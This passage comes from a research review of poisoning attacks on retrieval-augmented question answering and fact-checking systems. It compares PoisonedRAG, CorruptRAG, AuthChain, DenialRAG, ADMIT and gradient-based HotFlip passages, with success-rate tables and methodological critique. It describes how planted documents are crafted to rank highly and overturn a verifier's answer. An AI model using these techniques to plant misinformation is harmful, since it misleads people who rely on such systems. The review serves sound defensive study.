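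Findings about readers need more care when applied to fact-checking, because the readers in these experiments nearly always had to give an answer, whereas a verifier can return "not enough information". Qazi and colleagues also argue that an attacker must make a fact-checker return one particular wrong label, while any wrong answer lowers a question-answering score. This difference is smaller than it sounds, since only two of the three labels can be wrong for any claim, and later attacks on question answering, such as PoisonedRAG, also aim at one chosen answer. *ADMIT* (2025), which presents an attack on fact-checkers, criticizes earlier experiments for letting planted text outnumber genuine text and giving the system no reliable source.

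These experiments also use questions with a single checkable answer. *Factual Yet One-Sided* (2026) points out that a collection can mislead without containing any errors if someone fills it with true documents that all favour one side. A test that counts wrong answers can't detect this, yet real claims often involve cherry-picked evidence, so AVeriTeC has a label for it.

### False copies of Wikipedia passages

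In *Attacking Open-domain Question Answering by Injecting Misinformation* (2021), originally called ContraQA, Liangming Pan and colleagues made false versions of the 2,036 Wikipedia passages behind the validation questions of SQuAD, a standard reading test. Crowd workers, paid a dollar per passage, rewrote each one once so that it contradicted the original but still read well. A language model also produced up to ten versions of each passage by replacing names or phrases with different ones. In a further setting, the model replaced exactly the words that answered SQuAD's questions. The researchers added these passages to a million genuine Wikipedia paragraphs, including the originals, and retrieved five per question with BM25. The table gives results for DeBERTa-V3, the best of their five reader models, as shares of all questions.

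| Planted passages | Number | False answer in top five | Genuine passage in top five | Correct answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | – | 76.0% | 62.3% |
| Written by people | 2,023 | 44.6% | 74.2% | 58.2% |
| Model, phrases replaced | 19,796 | 46.5% | 49.5% | 50.9% |
| Model, names replaced | 18,233 | 48.8% | 48.9% | 48.7% |
| All of the above | about 40,000 | 53.5% | 45.6% | 48.1% |
| Model, aimed at the questions | 10,101 | 72.9% | 45.7% | 29.5% |

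A human-written passage with a false answer reached the top five for 45% of questions, but accuracy fell by a surprisingly small four points, because the genuine passage was nearly always there too and the reader model usually relied on it. The model-written passages came in sets of ten. As near-copies of the original page, they matched the question about as well as it did, so they filled the top five places and pushed it out.

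The loss in the last row of the table can be split roughly between those two effects. On the clean corpus, the reader gave 82 correct answers for every 100 questions whose genuine passage it received. At the same rate, accuracy under the targeted attack would have been about 37%. So around 25 of the 33 lost points come from the reader not receiving the genuine passage, and eight from it choosing a false answer when the true one was available. The split is rough because a reader can sometimes find the answer in another passage. On FEVER, Du and colleagues attributed only about seven points of each loss to missing genuine evidence, but their articles were not copies of the pages they competed with.

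The targeted attack did more than twice the damage of the combined attack with a quarter as many passages, so knowing the question helped the attacker more than injecting more passages did.

Liangming Pan and colleagues also compared human and model rewrites directly, by showing the readers each genuine passage beside one false version written by a person and two written by a model. Most of the wrong answers came from the model's versions. The model replaced names and dates, which are what SQuAD mostly asks for, while people made subtler changes, such as having Nikola Tesla work every day "but Sunday". The result may not hold for questions that need more reasoning.

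Crowd workers then answered questions for 500 of these sets, using only the text provided. They got 87% right when the genuine passage came with three unrelated ones and 69% when it came with three false versions of itself. The accuracy of DeBERTa-V3, the best model, fell less, from 87% to 75%.

### One false document per question

Yikang Pan, Liangming Pan and colleagues (2023), in *On the Risk of Misinformation Pollution with Large Language Models*, planted far less text. They used GPT-3.5 to write one document for each of 1,500 real Google queries and 1,534 questions about COVID-19 news. They answered the Google queries from 21 million Wikipedia passages and the news questions from 3.3 million news passages. Planted passages made up at most 0.02% of the Wikipedia corpus and about 0.1% of the news corpus.

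The experiments simulated one accidental case and three kinds of deliberate attack. In the accidental case, GPT-3.5 wrote background on the question, and any errors were unintentional. In the deliberate attacks, it wrote an article supporting a chosen false answer, changed a genuine article as little as possible to fit that answer, or restated the answer ten times in different words. The table shows the results when a dense retriever, DPR, passed ten passages to GPT-3.5 as the reader.

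| Planted document | Wikipedia: reached top ten | Wikipedia: correct answers | News: reached top ten | News: correct answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 37.1% | – | 20.5% |
| Accidental errors | 63.1% | 35.1% | 25.5% | 16.8% |
| Article around a false answer | 49.7% | 30.1% | 18.6% | 13.8% |
| Genuine article altered | 67.1% | 27.3% | 40.4% | 15.4% |
| False answer restated ten times | 48.9% | 23.7% | 54.7% | 9.3% |

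The restated answers did the most harm, although a human reader would find them the easiest to spot. They worked even better against BM25, which gives higher scores to passages with repeated words and ranked them in the top ten for 97% of the Wikipedia questions. With that retriever, GPT-3.5's accuracy fell from 28.2% to 3.5%.

The accidental documents reached the top ten for most Wikipedia questions but lowered accuracy by only two points, presumably because most of what GPT-3.5 wrote on those subjects was true. On news, where GPT-3.5 had less knowledge, they reached the top ten for far fewer questions but lowered accuracy by nearly four points. Pages published without harmful intent can therefore make a fact-checker that searches the web less accurate, and the loss will be largest on recent events.

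Yikang Pan and colleagues concluded that questions without dependable evidence are easier to manipulate. To measure how much true material each corpus held, they looked at the top hundred passages for every question. On Wikipedia, these passages contained the right answer for 83% of questions and mentioned it 17 times on average, compared with 58% and 12 times on news. Their results mostly support the conclusion. When articles written around a false answer were added, the system lost 19% of its correct answers on Wikipedia and 33% on news, although these articles reached the top ten much less often on news. But with altered articles it lost about a quarter on both, and with BM25 and GPT-3.5 the restated answers did more damage on Wikipedia. Scarcity of true documents therefore seems to be one of several influences.

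They tried three defences:

- A detector trained on passages from the same attack separated fake from genuine almost perfectly. Its score (AUROC, on which 50 is guessing and 100 is perfect) was between 91 and 100. Trained on other machine-written text in Wikipedia's style, it scored between 51 and 65.
- A warning to the reader that some passages might be misleading raised accuracy by two points against one attack, lowered it by two against another and made no difference to the third.
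- Splitting fifty passages into five groups, answering from each and taking the majority answer raised accuracy by three to five points, at five times the cost.

Giving a single reader more passages, in the hope of diluting the false ones, did not help.

### Looking for the same answer elsewhere

The voting defence divides up the passages the search returned, so it fails if most of them are false. In *Defending Against Disinformation Attacks in Open-Domain Question Answering*, Weller, Khan and colleagues (2022) instead searched again, because Wikipedia states many facts on more than one page. Obama's birthplace, for example, also appears on his mother's page. For each question, they had GPT-3 write roughly ten others that were worded differently but had the same answer, and retrieved a hundred passages for each.

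The system decides which answer to trust by counting how many of the retrieved passages contain it. If the answer to the original question appears in more than five passages, the system keeps it. Otherwise, it takes a majority vote among the answers to the reworded questions, counting only those that pass the same test.

They simulated the attack by replacing the true answer with a false one of the same type throughout the Wikipedia pages retrieved for the original question. The method came from *Entity-Based Knowledge Conflicts in Question Answering* (Longpre, Perisetla and colleagues, 2021). The table covers only questions that the reader, FiD, had answered correctly before the attack, so the two columns without the defence would start at 100%.

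| Pages poisoned | TriviaQA, no defence | TriviaQA, defence | Natural Questions, no defence | Natural Questions, defence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 87.0% | 90.8% | 50.1% | 63.9% |
| 5 | 61.7% | 71.1% | 17.5% | 29.7% |
| 10 | 49.4% | 62.8% | 9.3% | 18.5% |
| 100 | 13.8% | 33.2% | 2.6% | 9.1% |

One poisoned page halved accuracy on Natural Questions, a set of real Google queries, but lowered it by only 13 points on TriviaQA, a set of quiz questions. Weller and colleagues found that TriviaQA's answers appeared in many more passages before the poisoning. That difference matters more than the defence does, because with one page poisoned, the defended system on Natural Questions still did much worse than the undefended one on TriviaQA.

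Weller and colleagues' method counts how often an answer appears, which doesn't measure whether it is true. Suppose a false rumour concerns a small-town council and only one local newspaper has reported the facts. The true answer can appear in one or two passages at most, so it never passes the threshold of five. An attacker who plants six passages passes it easily, and the system then treats the false answer as the well-attested one. Rewording the question doesn't help, since there are no other true pages to find. They acknowledge that their method will be less effective for obscure subjects, but argue that attackers mostly go after famous ones. That is plausible for vandalism on Wikipedia, but much less so for the claims that fact-checkers receive, many of which are new and thinly covered.

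The simulation also favours the defence, because the attacker poisons only the pages that the original question retrieves. Any other page that a reworded question retrieves is therefore clean. An attacker who flooded a whole topic with false pages would poison the results for reworded questions too.

Even plentiful true documents help a system only if it reads them. In *The Synthetic Web*, Shah and Ozgur (2026) used GPT-5 to generate four invented worlds, with 15,476 articles on 77 websites, and asked 587 questions about them. Several independent articles supported the true claims. They then placed one false article at the top of an AI agent's first search results. GPT-5's accuracy fell from 65.1% to 18.2%, although it could make up to a hundred further searches and page visits. The agents seldom searched more when sources disagreed, and they stayed confident in their wrong answers. Counting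 sources would probably have favoured the truth if the agents had opened enough of them. The experiment did not test whether an attacker could get a false article to the top of the results.

### Training readers to spot false passages

In *Why So Gullible?*, Hong, Kim and colleagues (2023) tried to make the reader model itself rely less on altered passages. Each question came with five passages, and the researchers controlled the share in which a false answer replaced the true one. They added to FiD a small discriminator that predicts whether each passage has been altered, and trained it jointly with question answering. They also gave the discriminator's predictions to GPT-3.5 and, separately, asked GPT-3.5 to find the altered passages itself.

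With 35% of passages altered, FiD's accuracy fell from 63.3% to 30.6%, and the discriminator raised it to 36.4%. GPT-3.5 fell from 53.2% to 24.2%, and the discriminator's judgements raised it to 28.6%. GPT-3.5 scored 36.8% without any documents, so it would have done better not to search, even with the defence.

With a quarter of passages altered, 96% of the passages the discriminator flagged were false, but it missed about a third of the false ones. When GPT-3.5 served as its own detector, only 32% of the passages it flagged were false, compared with 25% for flagging at random.

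Swapping a name often leaves a clumsy text, such as one in which a man's wife shares a surname with somebody no longer mentioned. Hong and colleagues therefore had GPT-4 rewrite whole passages around a false answer. On a smaller sample of questions, these fluent rewrites lowered GPT-3.5's accuracy from 50.4% to 16.0%, while name swaps lowered it to 22.7%. The discriminator still helped after training on similar rewrites by a weaker model, but it needed training on both kinds of false passage to handle both.

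It is unclear what the discriminator learned. Every genuine passage in the training data was an original, and every false one had been rewritten by a program or a language model, so the discriminator may have identified the false ones by traces of the rewriting. Hong and colleagues argue against such a shortcut because the discriminator also worked on TriviaQA, which it had not seen in training. But they made the false passages there in the same way, so the shortcut would have worked there too. Yikang Pan and colleagues' detector failed on unfamiliar text, which is a reason to suspect a shortcut here. Running the discriminator on true passages polished with a language model would be a useful test.

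### When a model follows the passage and when it follows its memory

Weller and colleagues examined 20 TriviaQA questions that the reader model still answered correctly after their attack had poisoned every retrieved passage. In 13, the model had answered from what it learned in training, usually on an easy question such as which country Dubrovnik is in. In the other seven, the attack had missed another name for the right answer.

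A model's parametric knowledge is what it learned in training and stores in its parameters. *Memory vs. Context?* (2026) distinguishes conflicts between a passage and this knowledge, conflicts among passages, and conflicts within the model's knowledge, which show up when rewording a question changes the model's answer. Poisoning can involve all three at once.

*Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict* (2026) compares early experiments that seemed to disagree about whether models follow a passage or their memory when the two conflict. Longpre and colleagues found that models kept their remembered answer in 47% of cases when a passage had a swapped name. Xie and colleagues (2024) found that models followed the passage 96% of the time when it was a fluent text written to support the false answer. The suggested explanation is that the evidence differed in quality. This fits the greater damage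 that GPT-4's rewrites did to GPT-3.5, although three years of model development also separate the two studies. The quantity of evidence matters too. In a 2022 experiment by Chen and colleagues, readers given 50 to 100 passages fell back on memory less than 4% of the time.

FiD and GPT-3.5, the readers in the question-answering studies above, are long out of date, and their accuracy figures are a poor guide to current systems. *DenialRAG* (2026) suggests that newer models may resist a passage that simply asserts a wrong answer, because they check it more against what they know. But models can still be misled when they know the answer. In *Stale-Document Poisoning*, Ahmed, Galke Poech and Röttger (2026) collected 317 cases in medicine, law, software and platform policy where official guidance had reversed. They gave models a document with the old guidance and counted only questions that the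 model had answered correctly without it. GPT-5.5 answered 92% to 100% of the questions correctly unaided, yet a single outdated document overturned 74 of its 83 correct medical answers.

These rates probably overstate what a planted page could do among genuine ones, because an outdated official document is a more credible source than a page an attacker has made up, and nothing here contradicted it. The instructions also mattered a lot. When the researchers simply supplied the document, it overturned 30% of correct answers from Llama and 37% from Qwen, two families of open models. When they told the models to follow the document, it overturned 66% and 75%. Fact-checking systems usually tell the verifier to decide from the evidence, which is closer to the second condition.

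Wan and colleagues reached a similar conclusion using 250 items of real-world misinformation that GPT-4.1 could identify unaided. Fabricated evidence of the same refined kind was still harmful when it supported these items.

A designer could tell the verifier to rely on what it learned in training instead, but many claims concern later events. In the tests by Ahmed and colleagues, all 12 models in the main comparison were nearly perfect on long-settled medical reversals, but on recent ones GPT-4o scored 76% and Claude Opus 4.5 scored 87%. Models also seem to defer to documents on the wrong subjects. *Understanding the Interplay between LLMs' Utilisation of Parametric and Contextual Knowledge* (2026), the text of a 2025 keynote, reports that models were hardest to persuade about facts that change over time or are in dispute, and that whether a fact was of this kind predicted their behaviour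 better than how well known it was. On such subjects a model may resist a planted page somewhat better, but it will also resist a true correction.

Engineers have looked for a way to adjust the balance inside the model between the retrieved passage and the model's own memory. Some attention heads, which move information between parts of a text, appeared to favour the passage, and others the memory. Later work described in *Memory vs. Context?* found that the same heads can switch roles when the conflict changes slightly, so turning one off is not a dependable fix. According to *Seeing through the Conflict* (2026), current methods lean towards either the passage or the memory and adapt poorly to individual cases.

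A verifier's memory also makes poisoning experiments harder to interpret. If it already knows that a famous claim is false, a low attack success rate may reflect its training more than its skill at weighing evidence, and the same system could fail on a claim from last week. *Task Matters* (2025) adds that a language model used to grade answers may be biased by its own knowledge in the same way. Shah and Ozgur avoided the first problem by inventing their worlds and dropping questions that GPT-5 could answer without searching. An easier check is to run the verifier on each claim without documents and report results separately for the claims it already gets right, as Ahmed and colleagues did with their questions.

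## Experiments that vary the number of planted documents

A single planted document is often enough to change a verdict or an answer if the retriever passes it on. More planted documents help the attacker mainly by pushing genuine evidence out of the few texts the verifier reads, and they add almost nothing once that evidence is gone. Published results on this seem to conflict, partly because researchers divide the number of planted documents by different totals and partly because they test different numbers of planted documents against different amounts of genuine evidence.

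### One planted document, three poison rates

Suppose an attacker plants one false document against one claim, and the retriever passes it to the verifier with four genuine ones. The planted document makes up 20% of what the verifier reads. If the retriever chose those five from 823 items gathered for that claim, the poison rate is 1/823, or about 0.12%. An AVeriTeC store is about that size, and *Fact2Fiction* states its budgets relative to totals of this kind. If the retriever instead searched FEVER's whole corpus of 5,416,568 passages, the rate is about 2 in 10 million. The table repeats the calculation for five planted documents.

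| Total | One planted document | Five planted documents |
|---|---|---|
| Top-five list | 20% | 100% |
| Evidence set of 823 items | 0.12% | 0.6% |
| FEVER's 5.4 million passages | 0.000018% | 0.000092% |

In each column, the verifier reads the same texts whichever total the researcher divides by, so "a poison rate below one in a million" and "a context made up entirely of planted text" can describe the same experiment. The share of the top-k list is the better guide to what the verifier had to weigh. The share of the corpus indicates how hard the planted text would be to find by inspection, since a moderator who sampled FEVER's corpus at random would probably read millions of passages before reaching the false one.

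The reported poisoning rate for the same attack also depends on whether researchers count the documents planted for one claim or for all claims together. Du and colleagues' planted documents made up 15.5% of the combined corpus in total, but the 75 or so for any one claim were only about 0.0014% of the genuine corpus.

### Ten articles compared with one sentence

Du and colleagues also tested planting only one sentence per claim. Accuracy on refuted claims and claims without evidence, taken together, fell to 34.80% for CorefBERT, 34.08% for KGAT and 60.93% for MLA. The drop was 86% as large as with ten planted articles for CorefBERT, 88% for KGAT and 62% for MLA, so planting ten articles instead of one sentence made the most difference to MLA.

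Abdelnabi and Fritz found the same thing with KGAT in *Fact-Saboteurs*. One added sentence cut accuracy on refuted claims from 71.2% to 44%, nearly as much as two did. This isn't surprising, since such verifiers seem to accept a claim whenever any sentence supports it. Language models that weigh conflicting passages should be harder to mislead with one document.

### Five texts for each question

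The best-known attack on such models, *PoisonedRAG* (Zou, Geng and colleagues, 2024), uses five planted documents. It targets retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), in which a language model answers from retrieved documents. The attacker picks a question and a false answer, but cannot see the document collection or query the language model. Each planted document has one part that makes it resemble the question, so that the retriever ranks it highly, and a second part that argues for the false answer. These parts correspond to the two probabilities in the first section, P(retrieved) and P(flip, given retrieved). A variant for attackers who can see the retriever's internals optimises the first part with gradients.

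On Natural Questions, with 2,681,468 genuine texts in the collection, five planted texts per question (about 2 per million) produced the attacker's answer 97% of the time. But the system read only five texts for each question, so the planted ones could fill the whole list. Zou and colleagues also wrote the second part of each text to convince a model that reads it alone, reasoning that such a text would probably also work alongside others. The 97% is therefore good evidence that an attacker can get five short texts to the top of a large collection, but weak evidence about how the model answers when it also reads correct information.

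Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2025) made this objection in *Practical Poisoning Attacks against Retrieval-Augmented Generation* and checked how much genuine evidence five planted texts would compete with. For 50 questions from Natural Questions, they had GPT-4o-mini count the relevant texts among the top five retrieved from a clean collection. Most questions had fewer than three, and only a few had four. Five planted texts would therefore outnumber the relevant genuine ones for practically every question, even if the retrieved list were long enough to hold both.

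Later researchers re-ran the attack with fewer planted texts and longer lists of retrieved passages. *ADMIT* adapted it to fact-checking and let the verifier read ten passages, so even five planted texts left room for five genuine ones. Against GPT-4o on FEVER claims, the success rate rose from 19% with one planted text to 36% with two, 41% with three, 43% with four and 49% with five. On SciFact it rose from 28% to 75%. With one planted text and a top-five list, *DenialRAG* reports success rates for the same attack between 25% and 73%, depending on the model and the question set. With opposing evidence present, the attack succeeded far less often than the headline 97%, but these tests also changed the models, the scoring and sometimes the task, so the smaller number of planted texts doesn't explain the whole drop.

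### One document for each question

Several groups have designed attacks specifically for an attacker who can plant only one document. That is a realistic limit for someone who can edit one public page or add one entry to a company's internal wiki. The attacks differ in how the document deals with the genuine evidence around it:

- CorruptRAG, by Zhang and colleagues, presents the true answer as outdated and the false one as the latest information. A second version has a language model rewrite the text as ordinary prose.
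- AuthChain, from *One Shot Dominance* (2025), supports the false answer with a chain of invented evidence and expert or institutional authority.
- The *DenialRAG* attack names the true answer, explains why earlier sources got it wrong, and then reaffirms the false one.
- The attack by Lu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *ToxicRAG*, invents events that supposedly made the old answer obsolete and a group of institutions that accept the new one.

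Every attack except AuthChain requires the attacker to know the true answer. Zhang and colleagues argue that this is a small requirement, because an attacker can ask the system the question before the attack.

*DenialRAG* compares three of these attacks with a single PoisonedRAG text and with a plain injected instruction. The researchers used 100 questions from each of three question sets, choosing only those that the system answered correctly on clean documents. The model read five documents, at most one of which was planted. The table gives success rates on Natural Questions for four of the eight models.

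| Single planted document | Mistral-7B | GPT-4o | GPT-5.2 | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PoisonedRAG text | 68% | 33% | 55% | 46% |
| AuthChain | 87% | 51% | 60% | 38% |
| CorruptRAG, rewritten version | 77% | 44% | 82% | 76% |
| Injected instruction | 50% | 41% | 92% | 54% |
| DenialRAG | 89% | 55% | 69% | 44% |

No attack was the most effective in every test, and newer models were not consistently safer. GPT-5.2 was easier to mislead than GPT-4o with all five documents. GPT-5.5 resisted AuthChain and DenialRAG better than GPT-4o did. But CorruptRAG misled GPT-5.5 on 76% of these questions and on 91% of those from HotpotQA, whose questions require facts from more than one page.

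The scoring probably inflates some of these rates. A response counted as a successful attack if the false answer appeared anywhere in it, even if the model mentioned that answer only to reject it. This matters most for documents that discuss both answers, because a careful model is likely to discuss both in reply.

Much of DenialRAG's success seems to come from its explanation of why the true answer is wrong. When its document only asserted the false answer, without the denial, the success rate fell by 17 points on average across four models and three question sets. That may be why one document can prevail against four. A verifier that counts sources would side with the majority, but a document that claims the other sources are out of date gives the model a reason to disregard them. Real corrections look the same, so a fact-checker that ignored such documents would repeat outdated claims.

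### Why the same attack gets different results

Lu and colleagues tested three of the same attacks, also with one document, a top-five list and questions from Natural Questions. On the open model Llama 3.1 8B, which both comparisons include, they measured 30% for PoisonedRAG, 77% for the rewritten CorruptRAG and 80% for AuthChain. *DenialRAG* reports 56%, 66% and 83% respectively. The two groups used different retrievers, samples of questions and scoring methods. Lu and colleagues had a language model judge whether each answer had adopted the false claim. The results differ by 26 points for PoisonedRAG and 3 for AuthChain, which suggests that these choices can matter as much as the attack itself.

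The two collections may have differed even more. For Natural Questions, Lu and colleagues indexed only the 115 to 127 genuine passages associated with their 100 target questions, instead of searching the full 2.7 million texts. They then added 100 planted documents, one for each question, which made up about 45% of the index. Planted documents made up a third of the index for HotpotQA, which had 200 genuine passages, and about 1% for MS MARCO, a set of web search queries, which had 9,139.

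Each planted document in the Natural Questions test thus competed with little more than one relevant genuine passage. Lu and colleagues report that their attack succeeded on 86% to 91% of these questions with four small models, on 74% to 80% of HotpotQA questions and on 61% to 63% of MS MARCO questions. They acknowledge that these figures don't measure performance on the full collections.

Their retrieval figures need even more care, because they count retrieving any planted document as a success, even one written for a different question. By this measure, retrieval was 100% successful on Natural Questions. But if 100 of 220 documents in an index are planted, five documents drawn at random will include at least one planted document 95% of the time. On average, 47% of the documents in each top-five list were planted, which is more than two per list, and only one of those could have been written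 for the question.

The measure is more informative on MS MARCO, where planted documents were scarce. At least one reached the top five for 66% of questions under Lu and colleagues' attack and 88% under PoisonedRAG. On Llama 3.1 8B, Lu and colleagues' attack succeeded on 63% of questions and PoisonedRAG on 34%. If a planted document could work only when retrieved, Lu and colleagues' text changed the answer at least 95% of the time once retrieved (0.63/0.66), and PoisonedRAG's at least 39% of the time (0.34/0.88). PoisonedRAG's text was easier to retrieve but less persuasive. Retrieval was the main obstacle for Lu and colleagues' attack on this collection, and would presumably be a larger one among all 8.8 million MS MARCO passages.

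They ran each test once and may have tested the attacks on different samples of questions. Their attack beat the best alternative by at most 11 points, and sometimes not at all, so these results are not a reliable ranking of the attacks.

### Planted passages among credible evidence

All of these single-document attacks were designed for question answering. *ADMIT*, from October 2025, tests fact-checking under the assumption that credible evidence outnumbers the planted text, as it usually would when a system searches news archives or medical databases.

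The researchers drew 100 claims each from FEVER, SciFact, Climate-FEVER and HealthVer. Climate-FEVER checks climate claims against FEVER's Wikipedia passages, and HealthVer pairs health claims with a collection of 6,961 passages. They kept only claims for which the system gave a definite verdict on clean evidence, half of them supported and half refuted. An attack succeeded only if it reversed that verdict. A change to "not enough information" did not count, so the test was stricter than that of Du and colleagues, who counted any wrong label. They planted one to five passages per claim, each of at most 50 words, and had the verifier read either five or ten passages.

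A language model drafts a passage, and a stand-in fact-checker judges the claim after reading the draft alongside passages that contradict it. These come from a web search or from a language model's knowledge. If the stand-in keeps its verdict, the language model revises the draft, for up to 50 rounds. The attacker never queries the target system. Many of the resulting passages report an invented correction or announcement by an official body, much like those in the single-document attacks. On 100 FEVER claims, 41 passages changed the stand-in's verdict on the first attempt and 65 did so within five rounds, at an average cost of 1.3 cents each.

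The paper's headline result is an average success rate of 86% at a poison rate of 0.93 in a million. That rate matches five planted passages in FEVER's corpus, which two of the four datasets use. In the two smaller collections, five passages are 0.07% and 0.1% of the total, roughly a thousand times the headline rate. The 86% is an average over all four datasets and appears to come from tests in which the attacker planted five passages and the verifier read five. Planted passages could therefore make up everything the verifier read, an arrangement the paper criticises in earlier work.

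The other settings fit the premise better. With one planted passage among five, the attack's success rate ranged from 23%, for GPT-4o on HealthVer, to 67%, for the reasoning model QwQ on Climate-FEVER. The average over 11 models and four datasets was about 46%. The paper's text gives a rate above 50% with one passage, but its detailed results do not support this. With five planted passages among ten, the paper reports average success rates of 80% for open models, 67% for reasoning models and 65% for commercial ones. The reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, were no harder to mislead than the commercial models.

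FEVER has little genuine evidence on many claims, so much of a top-ten list is likely to be related material that doesn't settle the claim, whereas the planted passages all address it directly. Planted passages may therefore outnumber the relevant genuine ones even when five or more of the ten passages are genuine.

The attack's success also depended on how much the model knew beforehand. The researchers sorted FEVER claims by comparing the true label with GPT-4o's verdicts with and without documents. When all three agreed, the attack reversed 52% of verdicts. When GPT-4o's two verdicts differed, the attack reversed 75%. When GPT-4o found too little information with or without documents, the attack produced its intended verdict 98% of the time. As with the FEVER claims that Wikipedia doesn't settle, not all of these verdicts are mistakes by the verifier.

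The researchers also report that in every successful attack, the model's justification matched the false verdict. One of their own examples seems inconsistent with this. For the true claim that Florida is the only state bordering both the Gulf of Mexico and the Atlantic, OpenAI's o1-mini answered "refuted" but explained that the evidence supported the claim. A program that collected only the labels would miss this contradiction, though a reader of the full answer would notice it.

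All 11 verifiers date from early 2025 or earlier. The single-document results for GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.5 give little reason to think newer models are immune, but nobody has run this attack on them in the same setting.

### Why extra documents stop helping

Planting more documents makes it more likely that at least one reaches the verifier. If each document had an independent 50% chance of reaching the top five, the chance that at least one got there would be 50% with one document, 75% with two, and 97% with five. Real gains are smaller because documents written for the same claim resemble one another and tend to be retrieved or missed together. In the *ADMIT* tests, the retriever found between 89% and 100% of the planted passages, so extra documents could hardly raise this chance.

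Extra documents can also make the false answer look better supported and displace genuine evidence. The tests with five and ten passages help separate these effects. The table gives success rates on FEVER for three of the verifiers.

| Planted passages | GPT-4o reads 5 | GPT-4o reads 10 | Gemini 2.0 Flash reads 5 | Gemini 2.0 Flash reads 10 | DeepSeek-R1 reads 5 | DeepSeek-R1 reads 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
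| 1 | 43% | 44% | 30% | 30% | 47% | 55% |
| 2 | 54% | 53% | 36% | 42% | 57% | 61% |
| 3 | 59% | 59% | 47% | 48% | 61% | 60% |
| 4 | 63% | 57% | 53% | 49% | 67% | 60% |
| 5 | 81% | 63% | 84% | 50% | 86% | 68% |

When the verifier read five passages, the fifth planted one raised attack success by 18 points for GPT-4o, 31 for Gemini and 19 for DeepSeek-R1. When it read ten, the fifth planted passage added only 6, 1 and 8 points. The larger increase with five passages comes mostly from removing genuine evidence, because the fifth planted passage usually replaces the last genuine one and leaves the verifier with no opposing evidence. In a list of ten, it only adds one more passage supporting the false side.

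The researchers attribute the uneven rise to their strict definition of success, which excludes changes to "not enough information". But when they counted those changes too, the success rates for GPT-4o with five passages were 47%, 60%, 64%, 70% and 91%, so the jump at the end remained.

Saturation is the point at which planting more documents stops raising the success rate. A top-five list is saturated once all five documents are planted, because a sixth can enter only by replacing another planted one. Most of the paragraphs that Du and colleagues planted for each claim could therefore never have reached the verifier. With longer lists, saturation is gradual. When the models read ten passages, the average success rate across the 11 models and four datasets was 50%, 63%, 69%, 72% and 75% for one to five planted passages, with the second passage adding more than the next three combined.

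Planting more copies can make an attack less successful. Against Llama 3.3 70B on FEVER, injected instructions succeeded on 39% of claims when the researchers planted one copy and on 14% when they planted five. CorruptRAG's success rate fell from 30% to 26%. Repetition may make a suspicious text easier to recognise, but the tests do not establish the reason.

Having the verifier read more passages prevents planted text from filling the list, and against five planted passages it lowered the attack's average success rate from 86% to 75%. Against one planted passage, the average was 46% when the verifier read five passages and 50% when it read ten, even though the planted text fell from a fifth of the evidence to a tenth. Reading more passages therefore helps against an attacker who plants many documents, but not against one who plants a single persuasive document.

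### From one claim to a whole topic

Nearly all of these studies measure success per targeted question, with separate documents prepared for each, so their document counts don't show how many an attacker would need to influence a whole topic. If an attacker planted one passage for each of the 2,149 claims in HealthVer, the passages would make up 24% of the combined collection, so the poison rate would no longer be tiny. Writing them would cost only about $28 at 1.3 cents each, assuming that health claims are as easy to attack as the FEVER claims on which the researchers measured the cost. The attacker would still have to get all of them into the corpus.

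An attacker would need fewer documents in total if one document could serve several claims. The passages in *ADMIT* normally can't, because each begins with search phrases drawn from its own claim. When the researchers planted the passages for all their claims together, none reached an untargeted claim on three of the datasets, and on HealthVer the figure was 0.8%. They then replaced the specific phrases with broad keywords, such as the name of a disease, and planted five passages for each of 100 HealthVer claims. Passages written for other claims now affected 26% of claims. This figure appears to measure retrieval, so the share of verdicts that changed was probably smaller. Spillover is also more likely on HealthVer because many of its claims concern COVID-19 and its collection is small.

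Zhang and colleagues had a similar aim when they rewrote CorruptRAG's text as prose. Their first version could make a system answer the attacker's chosen question incorrectly, but the system still answered related questions about the same fact correctly. A text that states the false fact as part of a coherent account should affect both kinds of question. That would reduce the number of documents needed per fact, but an attacker targeting a topic with many facts, such as vaccine safety, would still need a document for each.

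## Machine-optimised passages compared with fluent fabricated documents

Most of the planted documents described so far are readable prose that states something false, and a retriever ranks them highly because they discuss the claim. An attacker can also build a passage from tokens (words or word fragments) chosen to raise its score in a particular retriever, whether or not the result makes sense. *Poisoning Retrieval Corpora by Injecting Adversarial Passages* (Zhong, Huang and colleagues, 2023) includes a passage built this way to attract questions about basketball, which contains "bulls" and "russell" among dozens of unrelated words such as "cinematography" and "arbitration".

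An attacker needs to know roughly what the claim says to write a fluent fabricated document. Building a gradient-optimised passage requires access to the retriever's internals, but the retriever can then return that single passage for questions the attacker has never seen.

### Choosing words by gradient

Many dense retrievers score a passage by the dot product of its embedding and the query's, which multiplies the two number by number and adds up the results. The attacker gathers a sample of queries, Q, and looks for the passage a with the highest average score:

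average score of a = (1/|Q|) × the sum, over every q in Q, of E(q) · E(a)

Here |Q| is the number of queries and E(x) is the embedding of a text x. The average equals the dot product of E(a) with the mean query embedding, so the attacker wants a text whose embedding has the largest possible component in the direction of that mean.

Su, Nakov and Cardie (2024), in *Corpus Poisoning via Approximate Greedy Gradient Descent*, calculate that a passage of 30 tokens from a vocabulary of 32,500 could take about 10^135 forms, which is too many to try. The usual method, HotFlip, starts from an ordinary passage and replaces one token at a time. It uses the gradient, which measures how fast the score changes as each number in a token's vector changes. Multiplying the gradient by a candidate token's vector quickly estimates how good the swap would be, without running the retriever on the new passage.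 The estimate is called "first-order" because it assumes that the score changes linearly with the vector.

Suppose embeddings have only two numbers and a passage's embedding is the average of its words' vectors. Two queries have embeddings (3, 1) and (1, 3), which average (2, 2). The passage has two words, "river" at (1, 0) and "old" at (0, 1), so its embedding is (0.5, 0.5) and its average score against the queries is 2 × 0.5 + 2 × 0.5 = 2. Each word supplies half of the passage's embedding, so the gradient of the score with respect to either word's vector is half of (2, 2), or (1, 1). The attacker then looks for a word to replace "old".

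| Word | Vector | Vector · gradient | Predicted change in score |
|---|---|---|---|
| old (current) | (0, 1) | 1 | – |
| piano | (−1, 2) | 1 | 0 |
| trial | (1, 1) | 2 | +1 |
| dose | (2, 1) | 3 | +2 |

The attacker picks "dose". The new embedding is (1.5, 0.5), which scores 4, as predicted.

The prediction is exact only because this toy encoder takes a simple average. In a real encoder, each word changes the effect of the others. Su and colleagues found that the gradient identified the best swap only 9% of the time and one of the ten best 58% of the time. Zhong and colleagues therefore computed the true score for the hundred most promising candidates at each step, kept the best, and repeated this 5,000 times per passage.

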